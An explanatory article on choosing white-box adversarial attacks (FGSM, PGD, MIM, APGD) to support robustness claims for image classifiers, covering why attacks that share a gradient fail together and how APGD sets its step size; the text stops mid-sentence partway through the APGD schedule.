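# Choosing white-box attacks to support a claim of robustness

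## White-box attacks and what a robust-accuracy figure means

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network return the wrong label. An adversarial example is an image altered within a stated limit so that the classifier gets it wrong, and an attack is a procedure that looks for one. A classifier is robust at a given image if no adversarial example exists within the limit.

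Nobody can directly check whether a network of ordinary size is robust. The evidence is nearly always indirect. Researchers run attacks on a set of test images and report the share on which every attack failed. Many papers use several attacks that search in almost the same way. How much the extra attacks add to the evidence depends on how each one searches and what a failed search proves.

### The threat model

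A claim of robustness needs to specify the attacker it covers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. They argue that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute.

In most of this literature, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder in theory, though aiming at each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed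 one, but the reverse does not hold.

A single number, the perturbation budget ε, defines the attacker's capability. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The allowed images form a small box around the original, called an L∞ ball of radius ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Budgets vary on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used 4/255, while *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used 0.062, almost four times as much. Results at different budgets are not comparable. A meaningful budget must also be below 0.5, because at that size an attacker can turn any image solid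 grey and no classifier can do better than guessing.

The threat model does not limit how the attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The robustness claim covers every image in the ball, including those a particular attack never reaches.

### The attack as a maximisation

The attacker wants a point in the ball where the label flips. The label itself is a poor guide, because it stays constant and then jumps, so it has no useful slope. Attacks therefore climb a loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the right answer. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, the problem is

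$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where δ is the change to the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this expression to put attack and defence into a single formula. Solving the maximisation is the attack. Choosing network weights that keep the maximum small is adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples.

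The attacker needs the network to make a mistake, and the search uses the loss as a proxy for that goal. A higher loss usually means that the network is closer to a mistake, but the two don't always match. Some failures of cross-entropy attacks, where the gradient of the loss shrinks to zero, stem from this mismatch.

### FGSM, PGD and MIM

All three attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L. It contains one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

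The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, came first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss around x as a straight slope. On a straight slope the best use of the budget is to move every pixel value by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(x,y)\big)$$

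The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With n pixel values and an average entry of size m, that is εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum, FGSM finds the worst point exactly. In a deep network it only approximates that point, but in 2014 this was good enough to make an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of attacked images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method's main advantage was speed, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack.

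Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single long step with many short ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues took this up in 2017 as projected gradient descent, PGD, and the name stuck:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x_t is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which returns the nearest allowed image. For this kind of ball, projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to between 0 and 1. Taking the sign moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by α, however small its gradient. This is the direction of steepest ascent when the budget applies to each pixel separately.

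PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball instead of at x, partly because the gradient at x may be misleading and partly because different starts can reach different local maxima of the loss. This random start is almost the only difference between PGD and the method of Kurakin and colleagues. Researchers often run PGD from several starts and count the model as fooled on an image if any run succeeds.

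The momentum iterative method, MIM (or MI-FGSM), dates from the same year. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept a running sum g of past gradients and followed the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep at each step, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterative attack. The division scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. Gradient sizes vary considerably between steps, so without this scaling one large gradient could dominate the sum. In the original version, the step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so the image cannot leave the ball and clipping to ±ε has no effect.

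Momentum is meant to steady the direction of the search and carry it over small humps. Dong and colleagues mainly wanted to improve transfer, where an attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. When they computed examples on Inception v3, an undefended network, MIM and the plain iterative attack each fooled that network on 100.0% of images, compared with 72.3% for FGSM. On Inception v4, which was not used to compute the examples, MIM fooled the network on 48.8% of images and the plain iterative attack on 22.8%. MIM also won both attack competitions at the NIPS 2017 conference. Its reputation therefore rests largely on attacks against unseen models. The white-box comparison could not show an advantage for momentum because the plain iterative attack already scored 100.0%. The comparison also provides little evidence about defended networks.

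The formulas have changed little since then. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents all three attacks in essentially this form.

### The three attacks on a two-pixel image

Take an image of two grey pixels, both at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and a classifier that knows two classes. A logit is the score that a network gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let the margin m be the correct class's logit minus the other one's, and suppose (the formula is made up for the purpose) that

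$$m = 0.28 - 3d_1 - 2d_2 + 25d_2^2$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the two pixels. The classifier is right while m is above zero. With two classes the cross-entropy loss rises exactly as m falls, and its gradient is a positive multiple of (3, 2 − 50d₂). The multiple drops out of the sign and out of MIM's scaling, so (3, 2 − 50d₂) is all that the attacks need. PGD and MIM both start at the original image here, with α = 0.05 and μ = 1.

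| Attack | Step | Vector whose sign sets the step | (d₁, d₂) after the step | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | (3, 2) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.03 |
| PGD | 1 | (3, 2) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.09 |
| PGD | 2 | (3, −0.5) | (0.10, 0.00) | −0.02, fooled |
| MIM | 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.09 |
| MIM | 2 | (1.46, 0.26) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.03 |
| MIM | 3 | (1.96, −0.24) | (0.10, 0.05) | −0.06, fooled |

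If the slope were constant, FGSM's step would have cut the margin by 0.10 × (3 + 2) = 0.50, far more than enough. The actual cut was 0.25, because the effect of the second pixel reverses once d₂ passes 0.04. PGD recomputes the gradient after half the distance, where the effect has already reversed, and so moves the second pixel back. MIM computes the same reversed gradient at its second step, but the gradient carried over from the first step outweighs it, and the image ends at the same point as FGSM's. A third step corrects this. That step would also take the first pixel to 0.15, but projection returns it to 0.10. Momentum would have been an advantage with a different formula for the margin.

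If PGD continued, the second pixel would keep alternating between 0.00 and 0.05 instead of settling at 0.04, where the margin is lowest. This happens because the step size is fixed. APGD, a later form of PGD, adjusts the step size automatically.

Anyone who had run only FGSM on this image, or MIM for two steps, would have recorded it as robust. It is not.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

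The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly and would still label correctly under every change within the ball. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition and notes that checking every change is in general computationally intractable. Papers instead use the name for the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack. Since the attack only tries images inside the ball, every image on which it succeeds is vulnerable, but some on which it fails may be vulnerable too. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack tightens the bound by lowering the figure.

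A successful attack is easy to verify, however crude the search. It takes one run of the classifier on the altered image and a check that no pixel value moved by more than ε. A failed attack could mean that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it, and the reported robust accuracy is the same in either case.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the average loss at the worst point in the ball around each input, minus the average loss the attack reaches. Robust accuracy measured with an attack can err only in the defence's favour, and by any amount, whereas an ordinary test score is as likely to be too high as too low. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and less than 10% under a better search.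 For an adversarially trained network that started at 47%, Uesato and colleagues could say only that the true figure was below 47%.

The true robust accuracy of some small networks is known. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a verifier that either produces an adversarial example or proves that none exists. On two of the networks, it settled every test image at every budget tried. It found an adversarial example wherever PGD had, and in every case it proved a higher error than PGD had, so PGD misses some adversarial examples even on small models.

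Sometimes an attack misses few vulnerable inputs. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports the same kind of comparison on networks trained to be provably robust. Repairs to PGD lowered measured accuracy by between 0.58 and 1.61 points, and on one CIFAR-10 network the result came within 0.46 points of the verified minimum. This is encouraging, but these networks were trained to be easy to verify. For most of the networks in published comparisons, no useful proof is available, so the size of the gap is unknown.

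A common reason for a large gap is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are misleading or vanish, so attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this geometrically, as the local gradient not usefully lining up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Masking can arise by accident. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that adversarial training can make the loss curve sharply near each image, so that a one-step attack starts in a useless direction, a more severe case of what happened to FGSM on the two pixels. Masking can also result from a defence's design, for instance when a component has no derivative or adds randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for these cases.

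### Combining several attacks

If even one attack makes a model misclassify an image, the model is not robust on that image. When a paper runs several attacks, the best estimate of robust accuracy is therefore the share of images the model classifies correctly under all of them, which has to be computed image by image. The lowest accuracy under any single attack is usually higher than this.

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 5, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves five images correctly classified, so the lowest per-attack average is 50%. Only images 9 and 10 survive both attacks, so the combined accuracy is 20%. If B had fooled the model on images 1 to 5 instead, it would have added nothing and the combined accuracy would have been 50%, although the average for each attack would have been the same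 as before.

Published results cover both situations. Croce and Hein ran four attacks, the set known as AutoAttack, on about fifty models and printed the separate and combined figures side by side. These are three of their CIFAR-10 rows, with the defences named by the papers that proposed them:

| Defence | Four separate results (%) | Lowest single result (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. 2018 | 44.75, 44.28, 44.75, 53.10 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
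| Wang and Zhang 2019 | 59.09, 33.61, 31.19, 64.22 | 31.19 | 29.35 |
| Xiao et al. 2020 | 39.99, 32.34, 79.28, 20.44 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the best single attack in the second row failed on 184 images where another attack succeeded. In the first row, it failed on 24 such images. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. They still recommended reporting image by image, because it also prevents claims that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another. The size of the gain depends on whether the attacks fail on different images, which cannot be determined from the number of attacks or their averages.

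### How precise a test on 1,000 images is

Because attacks are slow, many papers test on a sample. Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 images per attack. If half survive, the standard error of that proportion is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±3 points. At 5% survival the interval is about ±1.4 points, and with 10,000 images at 50% survival it is about ±1. If none of the 1,000 images survives, the survival rate in the population they came from could still be as high as about 0.3%.

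This error comes from which images happened to be in the sample. It can go in either direction, and it shrinks as more images are tested. It is separate from the upper bound, because testing more images does not make up for a weak attack. A test on a million images with FGSM alone would give a very precise estimate of accuracy against FGSM, rather than of robust accuracy.

Running two attacks on the same images allows a much finer comparison than ±3 points suggests. Suppose a model still classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly under attack A and 480 under attack B. If the attacks were run on separate samples, the interval around that 2-point difference would be about ±4.4 points, too wide to show which attack is stronger. On the same sample, only the images where one attack succeeded and the other failed affect the comparison. If B succeeded on every image that A did and on 20 more, these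 disagreements would split 20 to 0. Two equally strong attacks would produce a split that uneven about twice in a million trials. If instead B succeeded on 120 images where A failed, and A succeeded on 100 where B failed, the difference would still be 2 points, but its interval would be about ±2.9, so either attack could be the stronger one. Telling these cases apart requires the result for each image, which the combined figure also needs, but most papers report only the averages.

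Robust accuracy also depends on which images are counted. Mahmood and colleagues drew their 1,000 images only from those the model classified correctly before the attack, so their figures start from 100%. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used the whole test set, so images the model misclassified without an attack also count as failures. If a model has 80% ordinary accuracy, a robust accuracy of 50% by the first method is equivalent to 40% by the second.

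## Why attacks that use the same gradient tend to fail together

FGSM, PGD, MIM and APGD all use the same gradient to choose how to perturb an input, so they tend to fail together when that gradient carries no useful information. Surviving all four is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than surviving four independent attacks would be.

### What the attacks share

In their usual form the four attacks raise the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss. (APGD can climb other losses too, so APGD-CE is the version meant here.) They get the gradient from the same backward pass through the network. They search the same ball, starting at the original image or at a random point near it. The differences lie in how they turn gradients into movement:

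| Attack | Steps | Step size | Use of earlier steps | Usual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one | ε | none | original image |
| PGD | many | fixed | none | random point in the ball |
| MIM | many | fixed | running sum of past gradients | original image |
| APGD-CE | many | starts at 2ε and shrinks when progress stalls | a quarter of the previous move | random point in the ball |

Most of these differences are settings of a single procedure. To see this for MIM, set its decay factor μ to 0. The running sum then holds only the newest gradient, divided by the sum of its absolute entries. Dividing by a positive number changes no signs, so

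$$\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}) = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}\right) = \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

This is the iterative form of FGSM, as Dong and colleagues note. Starting it at a random point gives PGD, and taking a single step of length ε from the original image gives FGSM. APGD also reduces to PGD if Croce and Hein's update rule puts full weight on the new step, which removes the momentum, and the step size stays constant.

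MIM with a small μ differs from PGD hardly more than two PGD runs with slightly different step sizes differ from each other. Nobody would count those two runs as separate attacks, but MIM has its own name and gets its own row in a results table.

### Faults that stop all four

The point an attack reaches depends on its starting point, its settings and the gradients it computes at each step (APGD also uses the loss values). If those gradients are useless throughout the perturbation ball, no choice of settings will make the search work.

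In the extreme case, the computed gradient is exactly zero everywhere in the ball, although the label changes somewhere inside it. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero, so it leaves the image unchanged. PGD also leaves the image unchanged, because it computes the same zero gradient at every step. MIM adds up zeros. APGD halves its step size to no effect, and its momentum term is zero because the image has not moved. A random start does move the image, but only to another point with a zero gradient. With any number of steps and restarts, the four attacks amount to adding random noise.

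A wrong gradient can undermine an evaluation as much as a missing one. Some defences include a component that has no derivative, such as one that rounds pixel values. The software must substitute something for the derivative during the backward pass, and all four attacks then follow that substitute. A bug in the evaluation code would likewise affect all four.

The attacks can also fail together when the gradient is perfectly accurate, because the loss may peak at a point where the classifier is still right. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from a ten-class problem at ε = 8/255. They compare two altered versions of one image, both within the budget:

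| Version | Probability of correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | still correct |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | fooled |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first version, which is useless. Better optimisation does not help, since even a perfect search for the highest loss would select the first version over the second.

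Two bounds on the loss show when this can happen. If the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. If the loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has less than 1/K, so some other class must have a higher probability and the label must be wrong. With ten classes ln K is about 2.30, and between 0.69 and 2.30 the loss alone does not determine the label. Both of the versions above fall in this range. With two classes the limits coincide and the problem disappears. The range widens with the number of classes, and on ImageNet, which has a thousand, the upper limit is about 6.9.

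### Faults that stop only some

Other faults depend on how the attack takes its steps. FGSM fails when the gradient changes direction within its single step, but attacks that recompute the gradient may still succeed. A fixed step size can be too large for an attack to settle near a maximum, which affects PGD and MIM more than APGD. An attack can also fail because it stops before it has taken enough steps.

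The attacks also behave differently in flat regions, if those regions are small. If the gradient is zero only in a small region around the original image, FGSM and MIM never leave it, while PGD and APGD usually start outside it. If the search reaches a flat region after a few steps, PGD stops there. MIM keeps taking full-size steps until it finds a slope or reaches the edge of the ball, because its running sum of gradients shrinks at each step but keeps its sign. APGD continues by a quarter of its last move, then a sixteenth, and so on, covering a third of that move in total.

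Momentum can also help against a defence that adds fresh randomness each time it runs. MIM's sum of gradients averages away some of the noise, while PGD follows each noisy gradient. Croce and Hein dealt with randomised defences more directly by averaging 20 gradients at each point, and any of the iterative attacks could do the same. Momentum sometimes makes an attack worse, as it did on the two-pixel image.

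A loss surface can have many local maxima, and attacks that take different paths may reach different ones. Some of those maxima may not be adversarial examples.

Running FGSM, PGD, MIM and APGD-CE together protects against a badly chosen step size or an unlucky path, but not against a loss or gradient that is wrong across the whole perturbation ball, and those are the faults that can make a defenceless model look robust.

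### What four failures are worth

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model is either robust or not, with even odds before any test, and that a robust model survives every attack. Suppose also that an attack misses a non-robust model 30% of the time. If m is the chance that every attack in a set misses a non-robust model, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{all attacks failed}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,m} = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

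For one attack m is 0.30. Four attacks that miss independently have m = 0.30⁴, which is less than 1%.

Now suppose that 25 of the 30 percentage points come from a shared cause, so that one fault defeats all four attacks in a quarter of non-robust models. In the other three quarters, each attack misses independently with probability 1/15, which keeps its total miss rate at 30%. All four then miss with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)⁴, which is barely more than 0.25.

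| Attacks that failed | Chance that all miss a non-robust model | Confidence that the model is robust |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 76.9% |
| Four, independent | 0.0081 | 99.2% |
| Four, mostly one shared cause | 0.2500 | 80.0% |
| Two, independent causes | 0.09 | 91.7% |

Someone who treats the four similar attacks as independent will put the chance of being wrong at under 1%, when it is 20%. The second attack provides nearly all of the small gain over a single attack, raising confidence to 79.8%. Forty such attacks would still give only 80.0%, because the fault they share can make them all fail together.

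The second attack can beat that ceiling without being strong. If it missed half of all non-robust models, independently of the first attack, confidence would be 87.0%. Even if it missed five out of six, it would still do as well as any number of similar attacks.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the shared cause accounts for 25 of the 30 points, and nobody has measured the real number. If it accounted for only 5, four similar attacks would give 94.8%, more than the two independent ones. The argument against long lists is therefore strongest where white-box attacks are likely to fail for the same reasons.

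Attacks that use the same gradient could plausibly fail together on new defences. Developers test a defence against some gradient attack as they build it, and they keep the changes that make the attack fail. Removing the adversarial examples is one way to do that, but spoiling the gradient is often easier. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Shifting by 14 instead defeats the old decryption method but leaves the cipher as weak as before. He argues that any fixed attack often has thousands of such "defences". A defence developed this way against PGD would probably stop MIM too, since MIM uses the same spoiled gradient.

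### What the 2019 checklist says about similar attacks

Papers that leave out some of the usual attacks often cite the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues as their reason, because it includes a warning about near-identical attacks. Carlini's advice from the year before recommended gradient-free, transfer and random-search attacks but did not include that warning.

The warning appears in three places. The checklist's common pitfalls include the advice to apply a diverse set of attacks, especially when the model was trained on one attack approach. Under that advice is an instruction not to "blindly apply multiple (nearly-identical) attack approaches". The checklist places this among the pitfalls that may not apply to large categories of defences, rather than among the severe flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness.

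The explanation comes later, under the heading "Applying many nearly-identical attacks is not useful." The example is running both PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), Kurakin and colleagues' forerunner of PGD, which lacks the random start. The text under the heading makes the milder claim that running both is "less useful than applying one of these attacks and another (different) attack approach".

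In reported results, Carlini and colleagues would rather see a short table of diverse attacks, each tuned and adapted to the defence, than a massive table of similar, unadapted attacks. They do not ask for full details of every attack, especially when one closely resembles another and gives similar results.

The rest of the checklist recommends considering many different attacks, because no attack is strongest on every model. These include at least one attack that uses no gradient and one that sees only the final label, as well as adversarial examples carried over from a similar model and, for some defences, plain random noise. The checklist comes with a warning against following it mechanically, since its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

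Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, cite this work for a broader claim. They attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. After trying FGSM, PGD, MIM and APGD with cross-entropy on one network, they continued with APGD alone. One of their two reasons was that the literature clearly states that using multiple iterative white-box attacks is "not a useful form of analysis". (The other was that APGD had done better than its rivals in most earlier comparisons.)

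The checklist makes a narrower claim. It objects to attacks that are nearly identical, and "iterative white-box" covers many that are not. Changing the loss gives a different attack that is still iterative and white-box, and so does targeting each wrong class in turn, which the checklist recommends. The ballot paper's main technical result is a good counterexample to the sentence in its appendix. It comes from running APGD with two losses, one of which exposed weaknesses that the other did not.

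The decision was still reasonable for these attacks. PGD, MIM and APGD-CE use the same loss and gradient. On the network that Mahmood and colleagues tested, all three left some images correctly classified even with an unlimited budget, which means the search failed. Refining PGD and MIM separately would have been a poor use of time. A more accurate citation would be that several iterative attacks with the same loss add little to one another, and that a different attack should replace them.

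### Similar attacks can still fool different images

Adding an attack that uses the same gradient can still lower the combined robust accuracy, and it can never raise it. If MIM finds an adversarial example for even one image on which PGD failed, the combined figure falls.

This is correct, and it may be the full explanation for a model with ordinary gradients. Near the limit of the budget, a small difference in path can decide whether the search ends just inside or outside the region where the label changes. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* shows this on small MNIST networks where a verifier could find the nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when that example was close to the original image, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. A second attempt of any kind may succeed on some of the images that PGD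 missed.

But running PGD again from a new random start is also a second attempt. A gain from adding MIM shows that more searching helped, but it shows that momentum helped only if another run of PGD would have gained less. The gains can also be small once the first attack is strong. On the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, the difference between 17 attacks and a single strong one was within 1 percentage point, according to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024).

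Most papers report only averages, so this example of overlap between two attacks uses made-up numbers. Suppose both attacks succeed on the same 550 of 1,000 images, only the first succeeds on another 20, and only the second succeeds on another 15. Together they fool the model on 585 images, so adding either attack to the other lowers robust accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Such numbers don't prove that few vulnerable images remain, because attacks that use the same gradient tend to miss the same images. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the two attacks missed images independently, the same calculation would put the number of vulnerable images that both missed at 20 × 15 / 550, or about half an image in 1,000, and the combined figure would be almost exactly right.

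The estimate assumes that the two catches are independent, and it leaves out fish that neither net can catch. Similarly, it leaves out vulnerable images on which both attacks fail for the same reason. A large overlap in successes could mean that both attacks have found nearly all the vulnerable images, but it is equally consistent with a further group that neither can reach. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing which images are truly vulnerable and counting those that several attacks miss together. The verifier makes this possible for small networks, but the MNIST analysis covers only PGD, and a similar count for several attacks does not seem to exist.

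Adding attacks that use the same gradient can make a roughly correct robustness figure more accurate, usually by a little. It doesn't protect against a figure that is wrong by tens of points because the gradient is useless, and readers who see several attacks in a table mostly want to know whether the figure is wrong in this way.

### What counts as a different attack

An attack's name is no guide to whether it is different, and neither is the paper that introduced it. The useful question is which fault would have made the existing attack fail on a vulnerable model, and whether the new attack would have worked despite that fault. The answer depends on the change:

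| Change from PGD with cross-entropy | Faults it can get round | Faults it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| New step size, momentum or more steps | overshooting, stopping early, small flat patches | any fault in the loss, or in the gradient across the ball |
| Another loss | cross-entropy that is flat or peaks in the wrong place | components without a usable derivative |
| Another objective | searches drawn towards the wrong peak | components without a usable derivative |
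| Gradient from another network | masking peculiar to the defended network | weaknesses that the other network lacks |
| No gradient | all faults in the gradient | randomness in the model |

MIM is nearly a duplicate of PGD, and APGD-CE is a better-tuned version of it, because all three follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. APGD-DLR uses a different loss, so it can help when cross-entropy is the reason the others fail. It still uses the network's own backward pass, so it would not be enough for a defence that rounds pixel values.

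A targeted attack raises the score of one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack usually lowers the score of the right one. Carlini and colleagues point out that these are not exact opposites, so either may work where the other fails. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, has a different objective. It looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. Although FAB uses the gradients of the logits, Croce and Hein report that it appears to be effective on some models with gradient masking.

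Square Attack, also part of AutoAttack, makes random changes to the input and uses the model's output scores to decide which to keep. It can cross a region where the gradient is zero as long as the scores still vary. If the model doesn't output scores or rounds them off, an attack that needs only the final label can make progress, though it takes many more queries. Randomised models are the most common obstacle for attacks without gradients.

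Attacks that don't use the gradient are worth including because they can expose a broken gradient, even though they usually do worse than gradient attacks when the gradients are sound. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack was almost 9 points weaker than the best gradient attack and can have contributed little to the combined figure. It was still a useful check for a broken gradient, and it didn't reveal one. Croce and Hein tested four attacks on roughly fifty models. Some attacks failed badly on some models, but on each model at least one of the four worked well. Four versions of PGD with cross-entropy would not have been as reliable, because they use the same gradient and tend to fail together.

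Choosing attacks by their measured gains can overlook the risk that they will fail together. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes one such approach, AutoAE, which divides iterations among attacks at a single budget using a greedy algorithm that takes whatever helps most at each stage. This is sensible for models like those already tested, but an attack that adds nothing on today's models may be the only one that works on a new defence with an unfamiliar fault.

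Even attacks that differ in every respect are unlikely to be fully independent, because some images are harder for all of them. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) ranks images by the smallest change that each attack needed to fool a network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rankings under FGSM and BIM agreed very closely. Agreement was only slightly lower for three quite different attacks, including C&W (Carlini and Wagner). Some of this agreement must reflect real differences between images, since perfect attacks would agree completely. But it also means that an image that can be fooled only by using nearly the whole budget may escape both a gradient attack and a different kind of attack. The 91.7% in the example was calculated as if the two causes of failure were independent, so it is somewhat optimistic for a real pair of attacks.

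## How APGD sets its step size

PGD users must pick a step size, and a poor choice can make a vulnerable model look robust. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to set the step size automatically. APGD is a search method that works with any loss that has a gradient, including DLR, a loss introduced in the same work.

### Three weaknesses of PGD

PGD's first weakness is its fixed step. Even on convex problems, which have no false peaks, a fixed step does not guarantee convergence, and the result depends heavily on the step's size. On the two-pixel image, a fixed step of 0.05 kept the second pixel from settling at its best value, 0.04. If the pixel started at 0.05, a step down of 0.025 and then a step up of 0.0125 would bring it to 0.0375.

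Steps can also be too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a case on tabular cybersecurity data where PGD had been weaker than FGSM, the one-step method it is supposed to refine, because of its step size. With ten steps, PGD grew stronger as the step size rose from 0.005 to 0.10, and it overtook FGSM at about 0.05. A conventional choice had been 0.01, but ten steps of 0.01 can't move a value by more than 0.10, so the attack can't reach the edge of the ball when the budget is larger than that.

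PGD also doesn't adjust to the number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 starts exactly like a run of 20. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations. With extremely small steps it keeps rising for longer, but the results are no better. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Finally, PGD does not adjust its step size based on its progress. Even if fifty updates in a row lowered the loss, the next one would use the same step size.

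### The algorithm

APGD begins with an ordinary PGD step of size 2ε. Every later update has two parts:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x_t,y))\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

Here η is the current step size. The first line is PGD's update, which APGD treats as a proposal. In the second line, APGD moves three quarters of the way to the proposed image and adds a quarter of its previous move. MIM's momentum adds up gradients, whereas APGD's carries over part of the actual move after projection.

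After each update, APGD compares the loss with the highest so far and keeps the better image. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, it also decides whether to halve η. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The 75% rule is the main condition, and the other condition stops the search from cycling. Suppose that three updates each raise the loss a little and a fourth cancels those gains. Exactly 75% of the updates are successful, so the search could repeat this pattern indefinitely without breaking the 75% rule.

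Whenever APGD halves η, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to continue near the best image found. If η stays the same, APGD continues from its current image.

Croce and Hein leave only the number of iterations for the user to set. The other constants stay the same for every model and dataset.

### Why large steps come first

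A step of 2ε is the full width of the ball. Moving any pixel value by 2ε takes it to the edge or beyond, and projection puts it back on the edge. In this phase, the proposal is a corner of the ball, with every pixel that has a non-zero gradient as bright or as dark as the budget allows. The search can cross the ball in a few updates, but it can't settle on a peak that lies between the corners.

A search that started with small steps would climb the nearest peak in the loss and stay there, even if a much higher one were elsewhere in the ball. Croce and Hein cite the success of random restarts in PGD as evidence that exploring the whole ball is worthwhile. APGD does some of this exploring within a single run, then takes smaller steps to climb higher in the best region it has found.

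### The schedule for 100 iterations

The first interval between checkpoints takes up 22% of the run. Each later interval is shorter by 3% of the run until the length reaches 6%, where it stays. With N iterations, checkpoint number j therefore falls at

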